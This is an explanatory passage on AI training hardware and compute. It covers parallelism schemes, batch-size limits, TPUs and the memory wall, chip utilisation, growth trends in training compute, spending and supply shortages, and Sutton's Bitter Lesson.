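Data parallelism gives every chip a full copy of the network and a different share of the batch. Each chip runs its examples forward and backward through its copy and computes its own gradient for every weight. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. They communicate only once per step, but this exchange, called an all-reduce, covers a number for every weight in the network. In efficient versions, each chip adds up all the chips' gradients for its own portion of the weights and then sends out the totals, so it sends about twice the size of the gradient in total.

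Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across chips. In the earlier example of a tiny network with inputs 1 and 2, hidden values 3 and 1, and output 5, two chips could each hold the weights of one hidden unit. Both chips need both inputs. One computes its hidden value, 3, and multiplies it by the output weight 2 to get 6. The other computes 1 and multiplies it by −1 to get −1. The output is the sum of 6 and −1, so the chips have to exchange their partial results before the calculation can continue. In a transformer, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

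Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few whole layers. Each chip passes its outputs to the chip with the next layers, and in the backward pass the gradients travel the other way. If the whole batch went through at once, only one chip would work at a time, so engineers cut the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. Chips still wait at the start of each step, until the first microbatch reaches them, and again at the end, because the pipeline has to empty before the weights change. With p chips and m microbatches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the working time. For four chips, that is 3/8 with eight microbatches and just under 4% with 80.

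Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by giving each chip several separate blocks of layers, such as layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of 1 to 4. Using two blocks per chip halves the idle time but doubles the traffic between chips.

### What the exchanges cost

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, calculated how much data their servers exchanged when they trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, at Facebook. At four bytes per weight, the gradient is 100 megabytes, and an all-reduce between servers sends about 200 megabytes. Each server had a network connection of 50 gigabits (6.25 gigabytes) per second, so the exchange takes about 32 milliseconds, compared with 120 for the backward pass. The servers can send each layer's gradient while the GPUs work on the next layer, so the exchange adds almost no time.

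For a network the size of GPT-3, the full gradient is 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending twice that over one GPU's link of 25 gigabytes per second would take 28 seconds. Narayanan and colleagues completed a whole training step in about 21 seconds on 1,536 A100s by combining all three methods. The cluster held 16 copies of the network, each spread over 96 GPUs. If they split each layer over the eight GPUs of one server, as they usually did, the pipeline had 12 stages of eight layers. The table applies their formulas to that arrangement.

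| What one GPU sends per step | Amount | Time at 25 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, to GPUs with the same weights in other copies | 6.8 GB | 0.3 seconds |
| Partial results, to GPUs sharing its layers | 270 GB | 11 seconds |
| Layer outputs and their gradients, to neighbouring pipeline stages | 1.2 GB | 0.05 seconds |

Partial results make up nearly all of the traffic, and sending them over the links between servers would take up half of the training step. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recommend using tensor parallelism only inside a server, where the GPUs have much faster links, and pipeline parallelism between servers. In their experiments, a poor combination of the two could halve the speed of training.

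### Amdahl's law

Time that chips spend waiting for one another limits the speed-up from adding more chips, as the sequential part of a program does. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from N chips as 1/(s + (1 − s)/N), where s is the share of the work that cannot be split. If s is 5%, then 20 chips give a 10-fold speed-up, 100 chips give 17-fold and 1,000 chips give 19.6-fold, with a limit of 20-fold however many chips are used.

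Training on thousands of GPUs is worthwhile only because almost all of the work can be split among them. When Narayanan and colleagues went from 384 to 1,536 GPUs on a GPT-3-sized network, their estimate of the training time fell from 84 days to 23. By Amdahl's formula, those figures imply that two to three days of the training time would remain however many GPUs were added. That is under 0.01% of the job's 32,000 GPU-days. They also tested ZeRO-3, a method that stores the weights in pieces across the GPUs but does not split up the calculations within layers. It sends much more data between servers, and the same fourfold increase in GPUs cut its time only from 90 days to 74.

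The law also assumes that the job stays the same size. In practice, developers with more chips usually train larger networks on larger batches, which adds more arithmetic time than waiting time. In the same study, the speed of each GPU rose from 137 to 163 trillion FLOP/s as the job grew from a network of 1.7 billion weights on 32 GPUs to one of a trillion weights on 3,072, because GPUs multiply large matrices more efficiently.

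### Why ever larger batches stop helping

Adding chips to a data-parallel run means either giving each chip fewer examples per step, which leaves its arithmetic units idle while data moves to and from memory, or making the batch larger. A larger batch saves time only if it reduces the number of training steps.

Goyal and colleagues cut the time to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 29 hours to one hour by going from 8 GPUs to 256. They kept 32 images on each GPU, so the batch grew from 256 images to 8,192. With the same number of passes through the data, the larger batch allows only 1/32 as many steps, so they multiplied the learning rate by 32 to make each step longer. If the gradient hardly changes over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long ends up in nearly the same place. The gradient changes quickly early in training, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes.

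The network's error rate, with one guess per image, was 23.60% with the small batch and 23.74% with the large one. Without the gradual start, the large batch gave 24.84%, and with the learning rate left at its old value it gave 41.67%. Beyond about 8,000 images per batch the error began to climb, and beyond about 65,000 training broke down. A few months later, Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, cut the training time to 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs and batches of about 32,000. Their error rate was 25.1%, so they may have gained some of the speed by giving up accuracy.

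McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) offered an explanation for the limit in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. The gradient from a batch estimates the gradient over all the data, much as a poll estimates an election result. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so more examples make each step more useful. Once the batch is large enough that two random batches give nearly the same gradient, further examples add almost nothing.

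They called the batch size at the turning point the gradient noise scale. Its simple form is tr(Σ)/|G|², where G is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all weights. If 𝓑 is the noise scale and B the batch size, the best possible step makes 1/(1 + 𝓑/B) of the progress that a perfect gradient would allow. A batch a tenth the size of the noise scale makes 9% of that progress, a batch equal to it 50%, and a batch ten times as large 91%. The first tenfold increase therefore makes each step 5.5 times as useful, and the second 1.8 times.

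A developer can therefore shorten a training run by using more compute, but with diminishing returns. At the critical batch size, which the theory predicts to be about equal to the noise scale, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. With a batch four times as large, it takes 1.25 times the minimum steps and five times the minimum examples. Four times as many chips would then save 37% of the time and use 2.5 times the compute.

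McCandlish and colleagues checked the prediction by training networks at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The critical batch size ranged from 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million, for one that plays the video game Dota 2. The noise scale usually predicted it to within about a factor of ten. Harder tasks had larger noise scales, so their training can make efficient use of more chips. The noise scale also grew during training, since the gradient shrinks as the network improves.

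Language models fit the theory less well. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the simple formula assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, whereas developers train language models with Adam and the curvature is not expected to be so even. To measure the limit directly, they continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, from various points for 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss about as low as smaller ones did. This critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. Estimating it from the noise scale takes less computation, but gave values several orders of magnitude too low for these models.

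Merrill and colleagues used these measurements to train the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice as the limit rose, and reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. The limit was about the same for both models. A developer with a larger network therefore cannot count on using a larger batch, and has to use many of the extra chips for tensor or pipeline parallelism.

### Grids of multipliers and shorter numbers

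Chip designers meanwhile made each chip faster at matrix multiplication. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. Its engineers designed and installed the first TPU in 15 months, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) recount in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. The chip only ran networks that had already been trained, and Google continued to buy GPUs for training.

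The chip's multiply-add units form a 256 by 256 grid. The chip first loads one weight into each cell. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running total from the cell above, and passes the total down. A weighted sum of 256 products comes out at the bottom of each column. The chip reads each input from its on-chip memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves a lot of power because reading a large memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. At 700 million cycles per second, the grid can do 92 trillion operations per second.

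The TPU could fit so many units because it used 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying two of these takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers. A trained network usually gives good enough answers with weights rounded this coarsely. Google found the TPU at least 15 times as fast as a GPU of the same period, NVIDIA's K80.

NVIDIA added similar units, called tensor cores, to its GPUs, beginning with the V100. A tensor core multiplies small blocks of two matrices in a single instruction. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that the H100's tensor cores do 16 times as many 16-bit operations per clock tick as its ordinary units do 32-bit operations. Peak 16-bit speed rose about eightfold from the V100 to the H100. The H100's generation also added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic,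 and the next generation, Blackwell, added a 4-bit format.

Training is harder than inference to do with short numbers, because rounding errors can build up over many updates. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model known for its low reported training cost. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that no large open model had used 8-bit training before. To limit the errors, the team gave each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale and kept the inputs and outputs of each component in 16 bits. In trials on models with 16 and 230 billion weights, accuracy was less than 0.25% worse than with 16-bit training. But the tensor cores in the company's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100, cut off digits when adding up 8-bit products, and the chips lost time moving partial results to the ordinary units for rescaling.

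### The memory wall

Google's first TPU could already do arithmetic faster than its memory could supply weights. It loaded weights at 34 gigabytes per second, so it had to use each byte in about 1,350 multiply-adds to keep its arithmetic units busy. One of its main networks used each weight only 200 times per load, which limited it to about 15% of peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues found that memory limited four of the six networks they tested, and calculated that the K80 GPU's faster memory would have tripled the speed the TPU achieved.

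The imbalance has grown for decades. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that the peak speed of server processors grew 60,000-fold over 20 years, while memory bandwidth grew 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 30-fold. These totals correspond to growth of 3-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.4-fold every two years, respectively.

Those figures overstate the problem somewhat, because part of the growth in peak speed came from shorter numbers, which also take fewer bytes to move. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) avoids this by counting only 64-bit operations. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, so the gap widened about 5-fold. At Gholami's rates it would have widened more than 20-fold. More recently, 16-bit speed grew about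 7-fold from the A100 to the B200 and bandwidth about 4-fold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Bandwidth has fallen behind speed on all of these measures, but the gap on NVIDIA's chips has lately widened more slowly than it used to.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a more expensive kind of memory made of stacks of chips placed right beside the processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and its 2026 Rubin GPUs each have eight stacks. Each stack can deliver up to about 1.25 terabytes per second on Blackwell and about 2 on Rubin. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose about 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price of ordinary memory roughly halved over a similar period, until a surge in demand raised all memory prices in 2026.

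The chip companies Groq and Cerebras tried to do without HBM by putting the memory on the processor itself, which makes it far faster but leaves room for much less of it. Groq's chip reaches about 80 terabytes per second but holds only hundreds of megabytes. Ma and Patterson argue that language models outgrew this approach, and both companies later had to add external memory.

The memory wall affects running a language model more than training one. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together in one large matrix multiplication, but it writes its answer one token at a time and has to load its weights again for each. Gholami and colleagues timed two models of almost the same size on an Intel CPU: BERT, which processes a text all at once, and GPT-2, which generates it token by token. GPT-2 took much longer, although the two did nearly the same number of FLOP. Serving many users in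 one batch lets them share each load of the weights, but makes some of them wait.

Slow links between chips can limit training as much as memory does. To comply with export rules, NVIDIA built the H800 with less than half the H100's bandwidth between GPUs in the same server, so DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when it trained V3 on H800s. V3 also uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights, and the GPUs must send tokens to whichever chips hold the chosen weights. Links within a server were about four times as fast as links between servers, so DeepSeek restricted the choice of weights so that each token went to at most four servers.

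### How much of a chip's rated speed training reaches

Chips spend part of a training run waiting for memory, links and other chips, so no run gets near their rated peak speed. Engineers measure the shortfall by dividing the run's useful FLOP/s by that peak. A program that does nothing but multiply matrices reaches only about 80% of the H100's peak, according to a figure cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The training runs in that study, on 128 H100s, averaged 56%, which is unusually high for a training run.

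Larger runs reach a smaller share of the chips' peak speed. Narayanan and colleagues reported 44–52% on A100s, but that includes repeated work. To save memory, their program discarded intermediate results and ran the forward pass a second time to recover them. Without the repeat, the figures would be about 33–39%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on H100s.

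Zhao and colleagues found that training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s used 39–44% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The lower figure excludes the half of one calculation whose results a language model never uses. Much of the arithmetic ran in 8 bits, at which the H800 is rated about twice as fast, so the share of the hardware's full capacity was lower. Each step took 19.9 seconds and processed about 63 million tokens, and GPUs were idle for 2.06 of those seconds while the pipeline filled or emptied.

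Some measurements from 2026 are much lower. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks. They consider 35–50% healthy. Their average covers only the jobs with reported speeds, about a fifth of the work, and some of the reports were wrong. One job's reported speed was 54% of peak, but the chips' own counters showed 26%. The language model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) trained at 21% of peak on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs when the run was going smoothly, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

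Low utilisation also inflates Epoch AI's hardware-based estimates of training compute, which assume that chips run at 30–50% of peak performance. For a run that reached 20%, the estimate would be 1.5 times the true figure if it assumed 30%, and 2.5 times if it assumed 50%.

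## How fast the demand for compute has grown and what has met it

An estimate of a model's training compute that is 2.5 times too high hardly affects the long-run trend, because training compute has grown about 200 million-fold since AlexNet, though it would spoil a comparison of two similar models. If compute grows fourfold a year and the last estimate in a ten-year series is three times too high, the measured rate would be about 4.5-fold a year. Published growth rates differ by far more than that, mostly because researchers have measured different sets of models.

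### Measuring the trend

In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

OpenAI counted operations where it could. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million images, 90 times each, at 0.75 billion multiply-adds per forward pass. At 2 FLOP per multiply-add, and tripled to include the backward pass, these rounded inputs give 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to OpenAI's figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI then checked its figure against the hardware, since two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each, running for 5.5 days at 33% of peak, would do 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

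Other estimates involved bigger guesses. For one translation system, OpenAI knew how long a research version had trained. The production version had processed between 10 and 100 times as much data, so OpenAI multiplied its estimate for the research version by 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems going back to 1952. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every 6 months afterwards. They also identified a group of very large models, beginning with the first AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Compute within that group doubled about every 10 months.

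Epoch AI has since extended this database to thousands of models. According to its *Data on AI Models*, the training compute of "notable" models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. Notable models include those that set a record on a recognised test, gathered more than 1,000 citations or were widely used. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put growth since 2020 at 5 times a year for language models in the top five by training compute.

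| Source | Models measured | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All | 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All but the very large | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | The very large | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | Since 2010 | About 6 months | 4.4× |
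| Epoch AI | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

OpenAI's rate is so high because OpenAI drew one trend line from ordinary models in 2012 to the very large ones of 2016 and 2017, and so counted the jump between the two groups as steady growth. Growth looks much slower when measured from the top of that jump. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, and the researcher Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled. Epoch AI now leaves AlphaGo Zero and a related program out of its trend for the largest models, because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

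The current growth rate of 5 times a year fits the largest known training runs up to early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or 5-fold a year. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have taken the record past 2 × 10²⁷ by then. Larger runs may have gone unreported, because most leading developers no longer publish the details needed to estimate compute. The 5-fold rate is therefore much better supported for the years before 2025 than for 2026.

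When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score on each test, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's scores. On models with known totals, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true figure. The method also assumes that scores depend on compute, so its estimates are not evidence of how much of a model's performance comes from compute.

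### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they reach. Comparing AlexNet with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP shows how much each factor has contributed to the growth. In 2026 a run of that size is large but not exceptional. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

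The best guide to the hardware is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trained on 16,384 H100s, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. At 40% of peak speed, about what Llama 3.1 reached, the run would take 68 days. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so 100 days is a reasonable length for a later model's run. At the same 40%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days. The H100 came out in 2022, but it is a plausible chip for such a run, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that developers were still using leading chips for their largest models a median of 3.9 years after release.

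Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to compare them is to count how many times each one doubled.

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Model of 10²⁶ FLOP | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 GTX 580s | 29,000 H100s | 15,000× | 13.8 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.58 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 630× | 9.3 |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | 100 days | 18× | 4.2 |
| Share of peak speed reached | 31% | 40% | 1.3× | 0.4 |
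| Training compute | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 210 million× | 27.7 |

More chips account for half of the growth, faster chips for a third and longer runs for about 15%. Over 14 years, compute grew by an average factor of just under 4 a year.

Longer training runs have contributed more in recent years, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to them. For the ten largest models at any time, it attributes 40% of the growth to the use of more chips, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. For the five largest, the share from more chips is 48%.

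Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered public data on about 500 large AI systems built between 2019 and 2025, which they think cover 10–20% of the world's total capacity. In the leading systems, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Training runs also lengthened 1.4-fold a year, so the computation available for a run grew 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth they cite for the largest training runs. Counting only companies' systems and rating each chip at its fastest number format closes the gap, because computing speed then grew 3.0-fold a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 is 4.2.

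The largest system in their data was xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. It drew about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American households use. By November 2026 the largest known data centre was its successor, Colossus 2, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

### How much of the growth came from spending

Chips have become faster, but also more expensive. NVIDIA's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Since it costs six times as much, it would have to be about 100 times as fast, which is true only if the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the P100 uses 16-bit ones. If both used 16-bit numbers, the gain per dollar would be about half as large.

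At a fixed precision, hardware efficiency has improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 32-bit FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years on chips used for machine learning and every 2.5 years on GPUs in general. More recently, Epoch AI found that the average performance buyers get per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Nearly all of that gain came when NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over most of the market after mid-2024.

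Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for about $500 each in 2010. The pair cost about $1,000, while 29,000 H100s at list price cost about $1 billion. The H100 is 630 times as fast as the GTX 580 but costs 68 times as much, so a dollar buys only about 9 times as much arithmetic. At 32 bits, the H100 does less arithmetic per dollar than the GTX 580. Epoch AI also found that machine-learning chips do less 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than other GPUs. Buyers of machine-learning chips are also paying for large, fast memory and fast links to other chips.

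Spending explains between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the growth, depending on how one measures hardware efficiency. At actual prices, compute per dollar rose 9-fold, which leaves 24 of the 27.7 doublings to spending, including the cost of using the chips for longer. If FLOP per dollar had followed Epoch AI's 32-bit trend for the 12 years between the two chips, and 16-bit arithmetic had added another 15-fold gain, the total gain would be 400- to 800-fold, and spending would still account for about 18 doublings.

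Recent annual figures fall within that range. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. Higher spending therefore accounts for nearly 80% of the growth in compute, and the rest comes from a roughly 1.4-fold yearly increase in compute per dollar. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated slower cost growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016. They found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy was only 2–6% of the total.

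### Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that the company's GPUs were 25 times as fast as five years earlier, whereas Moore's law would have given only a tenfold gain. A 25-fold gain in five years means doubling about every 13 months. Huang's tenfold figure assumes a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law, but Moore's own period of two years would give less than a sixfold gain. Huang's observation became known as Huang's law, usually in the weaker form that GPU performance more than doubles every two years.

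GPUs fail even the weaker test, doubling in speed every two years, when they use 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI examined 47 chips used in machine learning between 2010 and 2023 and found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, close to the pace of Moore's law. That is a 4.5-fold rise in five years. NVIDIA's leading chips narrowly pass the test with 16-bit numbers. Their peak speed rose eightfold in the five years from the V100 to the H100, whereas doubling every two years would have given just under sixfold.

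Much of the rest comes from using shorter numbers. On average, the chips in Epoch AI's data ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers. For the H100, the factors are 15 and 30. Epoch AI equates the average gains from shorter formats with 3 to 9 years of ordinary progress. Faster 32-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of about 42 in the 630-fold difference between AlexNet's cards and the H100, and the switch to 16-bit tensor cores accounts for a factor of about 15. Only part of the factor of 15 comes from the shorter numbers, because tensor cores also speed up matrix multiplication in other ways.

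Gains from using shorter numbers are as real as any others for a developer whose model trains equally well with them. Counting these gains, Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. That is about 2.6-fold every two years, enough to satisfy the weaker version of Huang's law. Over five years it is about tenfold, which matches the gain Huang credited to Moore's law but is well short of the 25-fold gain he claimed for GPUs.

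The gain from shorter numbers is also hard to repeat. AI chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Without that gain, chip designers would need faster improvements elsewhere to keep up the 1.6-fold rate.

### Where the compute goes now

The final training run uses only a small part of the compute a leading developer needs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as two years before. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the table would have occupied less than 2% of that capacity for 100 days.

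In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users (inference) and research and development. In 2024, more went to research and development, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other developers. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that inference already accounted for most of the compute used for neural networks across the industry.

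Experiments use so much compute because developers test new methods before committing to an expensive run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer has to get the algorithm right before using a large amount of compute. Grok 4 may be an example of what can happen otherwise. Its developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some suspect that it lacked the rivals' algorithmic improvements. A developer's total compute can therefore affect its progress even when its final runs stop growing, because the experiments that lead to better algorithms also need compute.

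Developers' spending on compute has risen with their use of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

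Demand for models' output is probably growing faster than the capacity to supply it. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens per second the world's Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Emberson and Sevilla calculated the rate from the chips' peak speeds and memory bandwidth, then adjusted it to match 111 real tests.

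For requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the answer was 20 billion output tokens a second. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, typical of long coding sessions, it was only 500 million. Longer inputs take more computation, and the chips also read stored information about all the earlier tokens each time they generate a new one, so memory bandwidth limits their speed.

Emberson and Sevilla expect this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. They had no direct measure of demand, so they used rough indicators. Both the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers together had grown about tenfold in a year. They also estimated that software engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or Meta. The top of that range is a fifth of the capacity for short requests but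 eight times the capacity for long ones. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the fivefold margin for short requests would last about 18 months.

The tenfold figure may overstate the growth in demand for chips. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the increase comes from small models, which need far less compute per token. Capacity for long coding sessions has also grown faster than predicted. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, still less than half the tenfold figure, while total compute had grown 2.6-fold.

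Users noticed the strain on computing capacity in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their session limits faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex, its coding assistant, rose to four million a week.

### Capital spending and shortages

Most of this capacity belongs to a few very large companies. In 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*). The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*).

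Some of this money goes to land, buildings and projects unrelated to AI. But if spending on chips rises by the same 80%, and each dollar buys 49% more performance, new capacity should grow about 2.7-fold. Epoch AI has measured a similar rate from chip sales. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

Manufacturers have not been able to make as many chips as customers want. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. It also does much of the advanced packaging, the step that joins each processor to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory. That memory comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In March 2026 Epoch AI reported that packaging and memory, not the supply of processors, had limited AI chip production in 2025. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that he had not seen such a gap between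 demand and supply in 25 years in the industry. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand from AI pushed up prices in those markets too. In June 2026 eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* described the shortages of packaging and memory as growing.

Electricity is also scarce. A leading AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Computation per watt has improved at about the same rate as computation per dollar, so each dollar spent on chips adds roughly as much to power demand as it did several years ago.

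In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as quoted by the investor Tunguz, said that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", because it lacked finished buildings with power. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so companies that break ground at the end of 2026 can expect to start running chips there around the end of 2028.

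## The view that hardware set the pace

Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, then waiting for the power to run them, evidently because they expect more compute to produce better models. Researchers argued for that link long before the spending boom. Those who make the strongest claim hold that most of the ideas behind today's AI existed by the 1960s, and that the field then had to wait for computers cheap enough to use them. The evidence for this is strong over decades but much weaker for any particular five or ten years.

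### Cireşan, Sutton and Moravec

Cireşan and colleagues set their 2010 record on handwritten digits with plain backpropagation, which they called an "ancient algorithm". They wrote that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, and concluded that this progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they added that the future would belong to methods combining the two. Their evidence came from one small data set, and much of their accuracy came from the image-warping method of 2003. They also called training big plain networks on CPUs "next to impossible", although a well-programmed CPU might have trained their best network in a few weeks.

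Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), extended the claim to the whole field in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), arguing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The available computation seems fixed over the few years a research project lasts, so researchers improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use much more of it overtakes the hand-built one.

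Sutton gives four examples. Chess researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a machine that searched enormous numbers of positions beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In image recognition, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

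Sutton's claim is narrower than saying that hardware matters more than algorithms. Search and learning are algorithms, and his advice is about which algorithms are worth working on. He accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and that image networks still contain a little of it, in the form of convolution. He measures nothing and doesn't look for fields where methods that use a lot of compute failed. The essay therefore predicts which kind of method will win as computers get cheaper, but it can't show how much of the progress came from the hardware.

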